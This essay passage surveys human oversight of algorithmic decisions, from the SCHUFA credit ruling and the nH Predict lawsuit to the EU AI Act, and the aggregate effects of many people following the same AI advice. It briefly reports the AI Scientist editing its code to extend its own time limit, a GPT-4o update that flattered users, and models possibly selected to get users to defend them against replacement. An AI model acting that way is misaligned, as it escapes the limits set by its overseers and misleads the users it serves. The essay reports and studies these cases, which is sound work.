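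If Mitchell and colleagues are right, pass-through should rise over the year while the owners' unaided decisions get worse. If the owners learn from their takings, as Jones and colleagues' participants learned from feedback, they should instead increasingly follow the AI where it has done well and overrule it where it hasn't. The owners who write down their own decisions first would show whether this habit is enough to stop a weekly compromise from gradually moving all the way to the AI's answer.

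## When a required human decision counts as a decision

Many laws and contracts require a human to make or oversee a decision. Somebody then has to judge whether the person played a real part in it, a question that matters little to outsiders when a pie shop owner drifts towards the oracle's price. Courts have faced this problem with two predictors that predate today's chatbots, a German credit score and an American forecast of how long patients need care.

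### A credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay them. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

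Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. SCHUFA's position was that it only supplied a number and a lender chose what to do with it, which resembled the view that the person remains the agent. National Law Review reported that the court rejected this position and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

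The court relied partly on a finding by the German court that referred the case: banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was insufficient. The judges also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand that information from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have it.

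EU law therefore prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards must include the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court already had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

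The score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks (Verfassungsblog 2023). The same score could presumably be a decision when one bank buys it and mere information when another does. In effect, the court used a rough measure of pass-through. But banks would also refuse nearly every applicant with a low score if their loan officers read every file carefully and happened to agree with SCHUFA. To tell whether the officers were following the score or independently agreeing with it, we would need to know what they would have done if the same applicant had arrived with a different score. The ruling also doesn't set a percentage, so it is unclear how often a bank must depart from the score before the decision becomes its own.

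The same court went further in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had used their data to reach the result, and that a formula alone would not be enough. An agency that claims that the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

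In 2025, Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 to make the test whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), a parliamentary committee on human rights warned in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not meet that standard. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have.

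### A forecast of when patients will go home

In the United States, private insurers provide many older people with the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Some of these patients need weeks of nursing and therapy after leaving hospital. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages this care using a tool called nH Predict. The tool forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility by comparing them with similar past patients.

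One of those patients was Gene Lokken of Wisconsin, who was hospitalized in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. The insurer later stopped paying for his care in a nursing facility. His estate and several other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth on behalf of everyone in the same position.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that managers set targets to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, and that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who deviated from the forecast. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The health news outlet STAT had earlier reported that internal documents showed the 1% goal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

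The plaintiffs also allege a 90% error rate because patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. The win rate doesn't establish the error rate for all denials, because the people with the best cases may be the most likely to appeal. The plaintiffs say about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the survey they cite covered a different insurance market. If both figures were right, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180, and nobody would look again at the other 99,800.

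UnitedHealth gives a very different account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physician medical directors. The company says only these physicians deny coverage, after reviewing each patient against Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. The tool helps staff plan for a patient's return home and helps coordinators schedule reviews of whether the patient still needs care. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company denied the allegations about targets and discipline.

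Even on the company's account, the forecast could influence the outcome by affecting which cases physicians see and when, though physicians would still make the decisions. A physician who ignores the forecast may still see a case on a date it suggested. Coordinators also decide which cases reach a physician, so pressure on them to match the forecast would matter even if every physician were independent.

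In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims rest on documents in which the insurer told patients that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions. The court must determine whether the insurer kept that promise.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, but it does not have to hand over the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but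 naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, which may have contributed to the increase.

The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Under the District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to sue as a class, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the District Court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others in its *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September. A similar case against another insurer, Humana, had also not reached the class stage in July, when the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky set new deadlines in its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

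### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

Both cases concern decisions that companies had already made. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
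- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

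These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The law is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, but people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but pay little attention to whether they realistically can do it at each decision. A bank could train its loan officers on automation bias and give them an override button, but assign them more files than they can read. Whether that bank complied would depend largely on how regulators interpret words such as "effectively" and "support".

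### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the usual phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly, with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

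Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles could meet both if its commander understands its limits and it holds fire whenever the commander would have good reason to. By contrast, suppose a soldier approves a hundred targets an hour and would have approved a hospital if it had appeared on the screen. A human is in the loop, but the strikes don't track any reason to spare a hospital.

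The pie shop with the card company's free oracle fails the tracking condition when judged by the owner's reasons, because its price stayed the same whatever the owner wanted. The oracle tracked the card company's reasons very well, so whether the condition is met depends on whose reasons count.

Tracking is also hard to verify, since it concerns what a system would do in situations that may never have come up. Tracing is easier to fake, because an organisation can put somebody's name on a form and send them on a training course without giving them any real understanding of the system.

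On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The governments did not settle whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. American military policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may not require a person to approve every strike. The drafters will probably have to decide whether to require that approval or accept something closer to tracking and tracing.

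### How a human reviewer can make things worse

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. If critics object that an algorithm is unreliable, an agency can add a human reviewer and go ahead, which seems to answer the objection but leaves the algorithm as unreliable as before. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence.

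The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described another harm, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A 2018 crash in Arizona fits this description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators faulted the driver, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to address their complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

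In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) apply this idea to AI agents. They argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, having control over it, and intervening in time. Companies tend to offer only the last of these, through pause buttons and approval prompts, which are little use to someone who can't tell when to intervene. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past a time limit in testing, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who saw only the finished results could easily have missed this.

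Passi and Singh think AI agents will always need human oversight, and *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, calls it a necessary safeguard. But these critics object that the law and the companies put most of the burden on one person. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people than on the relationship between a system and its designated human.

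### What a named person adds

One reason to keep a named person is that people behave differently when they have to answer for a decision. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors.

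The benefit depends on what people have to answer for. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, staff had to answer for departing from the forecast, which would give them a strong reason to follow it even when it was wrong. They could also easily become a moral crumple zone, because they could be disciplined for departing from the forecast and blamed for following it.

A named decision-maker also gives the people affected someone to complain to. In the SCHUFA case, the credit agency said that lenders decided, but lenders generally couldn't explain the score. The court had to assign the decision to somebody before the applicant could use her rights. In the Minnesota case, the patients' surviving claims rest on the insurer's promise that staff and physicians would decide, which the insurer may have broken.

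This defence works best when the person accountable for a decision also has the power to change it. That person may be a manager who sets the targets rather than the nurse who has to meet them.

### Time, information, authority and refusals

The courts' questions and the critics' complaints suggest some practical tests of whether a person is really deciding. The simplest is time, because it can set a hard limit. Suppose a loan officer has eight hours for 120 applications and needs 15 minutes to read each file properly. The officer can read at most 32 and, however conscientious, must effectively rely on the score for the other 88.

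Information matters because an officer who sees only the score has no grounds for disagreeing with it. The officer needs either the reasons behind the score or facts that the system lacks, such as a recent payslip. Records of what happened to people who refused are better evidence of authority than job descriptions, so the disclosure of pay and disciplinary records in the Minnesota case could be very important. Crick adds contestability, meaning that the people affected can challenge the result.

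How often people refuse is the hardest evidence to interpret. Suppose 1,000 applicants have low scores, and 50 of those scores are wrong because of mistakes in the records.

| Loan officer | Scores overruled | Wrong scores caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always follows the score | 2 | 2 |
| Overrules at random | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| Reads the files | 50 | 40 |

The last two officers refuse equally often, but only one of them is a safeguard. A bank that wanted to look independent could tell its staff to overrule one score in twenty, which would make the refusal rate look reasonable but do almost nothing for applicants. To find out whether officers catch mistakes, an auditor would have to recheck a random sample of files or plant known mistakes, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. A low refusal rate is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that an officer is careless. If only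 two of the 1,000 scores were wrong, the first officer would have caught them both.

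## Many people acting on one system's advice

An auditor can recheck a bank's files to find out whether each loan officer is really deciding. But checking individual decisions can miss their combined effect. Thousands of drivers may each have a good reason to follow a route app and be free to ignore it, yet together cause a traffic jam that none of them would have chosen. People disagree about whether millions of users of one system are still acting separately or have in effect become the means by which it acts.

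### A shortcut for 4,000 drivers

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning. The main road always takes 30 minutes. A side street takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The side street is faster for a driver alone on it, so an app that answers each request as if nobody else were asking will recommend it to everyone.

| Drivers on the side street | Side street takes | Main road takes | Average journey |
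|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 27.5 minutes |
| 2,000 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4,000 | 50 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |

If drivers could see the delays and choose for themselves, they would keep switching to the street until it no longer saved anyone time, which would happen at about 2,000 drivers. Average travel time would be lowest with only 1,000 drivers on the street, but the other 3,000 would then be ten minutes slower and would want to switch.

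In some road networks, adding a road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver picks the fastest route for themselves. This is called Braess's paradox, and Gwern notes that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of causing it, especially in Los Angeles.

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records of trips and routes from real navigation services. When every driver followed a service, drivers used 4–14% fewer stretches of road than when nobody did. The effect on carbon emissions in heavy traffic varied widely. In Milan, universal use of Google Maps or TomTom cut emissions by 19–22%. In Rome, Bing Maps cut emissions most when a fifth of drivers used it, and at higher levels of use it raised them by up to 9%. TomTom's eco-routing, which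 takes fuel use into account, followed much the same pattern as the others.

### A penny each

A very small influence on each person can add up to a large total effect. Suppose a shopping assistant leads each of a million users to spend a penny more a day, while each user's spending varies by about £1 from day to day for unrelated reasons. The extra pennies add up to £10,000 a day. The unrelated variation mostly cancels out because it grows only with the square root of the number of users, to about £1 × √1,000,000 = £1,000. The assistant's effect is obvious in the total, but one user would need about 110 years of records before the extra spending added up to twice the unrelated variation.

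People tend to follow only part of the advice they get, but that doesn't help much here. If users resisted nearly two-thirds of the push, as the South Korean pension savers did on average, £3,700 of it would remain.

The calculation changes if people's variations are related. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average:

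variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

*N* is the number of people or models, σ is how much each one varies and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second stays the same. If the million shoppers' spending had a correlation of only 0.01, perhaps because they all read the same daily recommendations, the total would typically vary by £100,000 instead of £1,000. Shared day-to-day mistakes could therefore matter more than a steady push of a penny.

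### How alike the advice is

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected dozens of language models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. Different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 on a similarity measure where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

Unrelated requests are a very weak comparison, though, because any two answers to the same question share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it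 to a river. Nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much more varied people's answers would be.

Similar mistakes can do harm, though similar wording alone does little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on 568 questions with known outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. By the formula above, averaging three such models reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. Part of the correlation probably arises because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprises too, and Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

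Better models may not solve this. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more alike between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. In a simulated market, the models' agreement helped push prices towards the true value when their information was accurate. But when they all read commentary that wrongly called the asset overpriced, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline.

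Relying on the same advice can do harm even when the advice is good. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiters or buy a more accurate ranking that is available to both. If both buy the ranking, the firm that hires second gets the candidate ranked second, even though its own recruiters might have found someone better.

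Suppose the average hire scores 72 when both firms use their own recruiters. If one firm switches to the ranking, its average rises to 76 and its rival's falls to 69. The rival then switches too, and both end up with 70. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that the loss is limited in a related model of hiring and concludes that the danger there doesn't seem serious, but it leaves open whether the same is true in other models.

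The people being judged can suffer more than the firms. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly reject 0.8% of applicants. If the actual figure is 4%, it is five times what independent mistakes would produce. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed this ratio as a measure of how far shared systems fail the same people. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Building on the same general-purpose model raised it only sometimes, depending on how developers adapted the model to each task.

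### Financial advice

Investment advice is supposed to depend on the client. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 products. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of what predicted the recommendation, and income for very little. When required to search the web, three of the four models gave different clients more similar portfolios, apparently because the searches led to the same current products.

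*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage money for millions of clients. The agents' opinions vary about as much as those of two independent investors. This assumes that 40% of the variation in opinions comes from clients' own circumstances and that one company has about 80% of users, as one measure of chatbot use suggests. If providers had equal shares of users, the figure would rise only to 3.5 independent investors.

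In the simulation, the market-wide selling came from automatic rules that reduce a client's risk when prices become volatile or losses mount. The shared opinions didn't cause it, because they mostly moved money from one share to another. Varying the rules between clients, spreading the trades over several days and limiting the total sold at once together reduced the worst sell-offs by 63%, while spreading clients across more AI providers made almost no difference. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it suggests that making people act at the same moment can be more dangerous than giving them the same opinion.

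### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

The best evidence that shared advice has effects outside a laboratory comes from a large public hospital in China's Sichuan province. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments in June and early July 2025. The analysis covers 11,666 visits to doctors who saw patients both with and without access.

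The chatbot nearly always attached a warning when it discussed antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Tests came up in 58.2% of its replies and 8.5% of patients' messages.

Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from an average of 23%. Only 17% of them used it. If the offer affected only those who used it, using the chatbot reduced the chance of a prescription by about 27 points and raised the chance of a test by about 16.

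Chen and colleagues attribute the direction of the advice mainly to caution that developers train into their models. A developer faces legal risk if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, but patients and hospitals, not the developer, pay for unnecessary tests. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective. Six other models, given the same opening messages, also recommended tests much more freely than drugs. The share of drug mentions without a warning ranged from 10% to 56% across models, which suggests that the amount of caution is a design choice and doesn't simply follow from the medical evidence.

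The tendency to suggest tests could be partly good medicine, since a careful doctor who couldn't examine a patient might also suggest one. Overprescription is common in China, so fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know whether patients were better off overall.

### One wrong polling date

When many people rely on one system, they can all be misled at once, even if the system is as accurate as the sources it replaces. Suppose 100,000 voters in a county each ask a different friend when to vote, and each friend has a 10% chance of being wrong. About 10,000 voters will get the wrong date. If they all ask one chatbot that gives everyone the same answer and has the same 10% chance of being wrong, the average number misled is still 10,000, but there is a 90% chance that nobody gets the wrong date and a 10% chance that all 100,000 do.

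A voter who checked one chatbot's answer with a second chatbot would catch an error only if the second one didn't share it. Testers can't tell from a chatbot's overall error rate whether voters who ask it the same question get the same wrong answer. They would have to ask each question many times, in the words different voters use, and see whether the wrong answers match.

### Correlation without an agent

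The misled voters were not an agent, because although they made the same mistake, neither they nor the chatbot was trying to bring anything about. A crowd passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency only if something responds to the total effect of people's actions and adjusts those actions towards a goal.

For a crowd to act as part of one system, it needs both a common objective and feedback from the combined result of its actions. The hospital's chatbot pushed thousands of patients in one direction, but as far as anyone knows, it would have kept recommending tests even if the laboratory had run out of capacity. The automatic selling in Kohli's simulation responds to the total, since falling prices trigger more sales and push prices down further, but nothing in that loop aims at a crash.

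*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that appeared coordinated but acted against their own interests. Fifty copies of an OpenAI model chose between two identical roads each day. When a message named the less crowded road, journeys averaged 64 minutes, close to the ideal of 60. Adding a one-sentence warning that many drivers might see the same message and switch raised the average to 95. About 96% of the agents then stayed on the same jammed road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but almost none did, even after 100 rounds.

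### Three loops with feedback

A navigation service that re-plans on live traffic does get feedback from the total traffic. In the town with the side street, it would detect the street filling up and start sending drivers to the main road. If it picks the fastest route for each driver, traffic on the street will settle at around 2,000 cars, or swing back and forth if the service redirects everybody at once. The 4,000 drivers are then pursuing separate aims with a shared source of information.

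Now suppose the service aims for the lowest average journey time. It has to keep 3,000 drivers on a road that is ten minutes slower for them. If it learns that a quarter of drivers ignore its advice, it can tell all 4,000 to take the main road and rely on 1,000 to go the other way. Every driver can still refuse, but the plan now depends on some of them refusing. This service comes much closer to acting through its users. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that real services optimise each request separately, since a service can't make drivers comply.

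When a developer retrains a chatbot on user ratings, the feedback loop is slower and its objective is higher ratings. As with the million shoppers, a large sample makes small differences detectable. If two styles of advice each receive a million ratings, and 60.3% of users like one and 60.0% like the other, the difference is more than four times its standard error. Training could therefore follow a preference too slight for any user to notice.

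OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and said that an added training signal based on user ratings may have contributed. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude above average, and that these conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who sends feedback could explain the increase.

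This loop is probably an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, but the agent would be the company together with its training process. It steers towards high ratings, so it would influence what users do in the world only where that affected how they rated the advice. People at the company can also stop it, as they did with the flattering update.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had become attached to the older model campaigned to keep it, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. The campaigners shared an aim and reacted to what the company did, so they were an agent, as any pressure group is. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o was directing them. Even if some of them asked it to draft their complaints, the model wasn't retrained in response to the campaign's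 progress.

A model whose users defend it stays in service longer than one that nobody would miss. If developers repeatedly kept the traits users fought for, later models could become very good at getting users to defend them, without any model having had that goal.

### What breaks up the correlation

People don't all ask the same question. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues gave AI models prompts written by 1,000 people and simulated the effects of following the advice for life (*AI Financial Advice*, 2026). According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), women's prompts led to nearly $60,000 less wealth than men's. About two-thirds of the difference came from how the prompts were written, and the rest came from the models treating gender itself as relevant.

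Local knowledge helps as well. In the hospital, most of the changes in treatment came from doctors who said they were open to patients' own information, and few came from those who stressed their own authority. The doctors didn't treat their other patients differently. Twelve groups of people who played Ezaki and colleagues' road game stayed split almost evenly between the roads, despite the warning. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 AI agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided, and their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

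Competition between systems seems to help less. The navigation services' routes overlapped by 76% on average, and Cornacchia and colleagues got similar results whether drivers chose between services or all used the same one. The six other models in the health-care study all showed the same tendency.

The main weakness of the counter-argument is that variety cancels out mistakes but doesn't remove a tendency that all the advice shares. Women and men got different financial advice, but the models still moved people overall towards the saving and investing that textbooks recommend. In the shopping example, each user's spending already varied by a hundred times as much as the assistant changed it, yet the total change was still £10,000. To remove it, some users would have to change their spending in the opposite direction, or people would have to notice the total and react to it, as the players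 did when they saw an empty road.

### Measuring the crowd

Experiments that randomise individual users can miss these effects entirely. If 40 of the 4,000 drivers got the route app and the rest stayed on the main road, the 40 would save nearly 20 minutes each, and the app would look excellent. To detect the effects, researchers would have to give the app to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then compare the towns. The same design could measure how much a financial chatbot changes total borrowing, or how much a medical chatbot changes total testing.

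To measure correlation between models' answers, researchers need a reasonable estimate of how often independent models would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the apparent agreement between models disappeared once they allowed for some questions being harder than others. But this adjustment can also hide real agreement, because a question looks hard if all the models in a study make the same mistake on it. A fairer comparison might be with people who make the same decisions without AI.

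Counting AI providers is unlikely to be enough to predict forced selling. Across 240 simulated economies, the concentration of providers explained none of the variation in later forced selling, while an index based on the AI agents' total trades, public prices and an estimate of how far trades move prices explained 56% of it.

Testing whether a service is acting through its users takes a different experiment. Researchers could pay 500 drivers to take the side street against the app's advice. If the app's advice to everyone else stays the same, there is no feedback. If the app sends fewer drivers there, it is responding to the total, but that alone doesn't show what it is optimizing for. The clearest sign that it is acting through its users would be if it ever sent a driver down the slower road when its own estimates showed that the other was faster.
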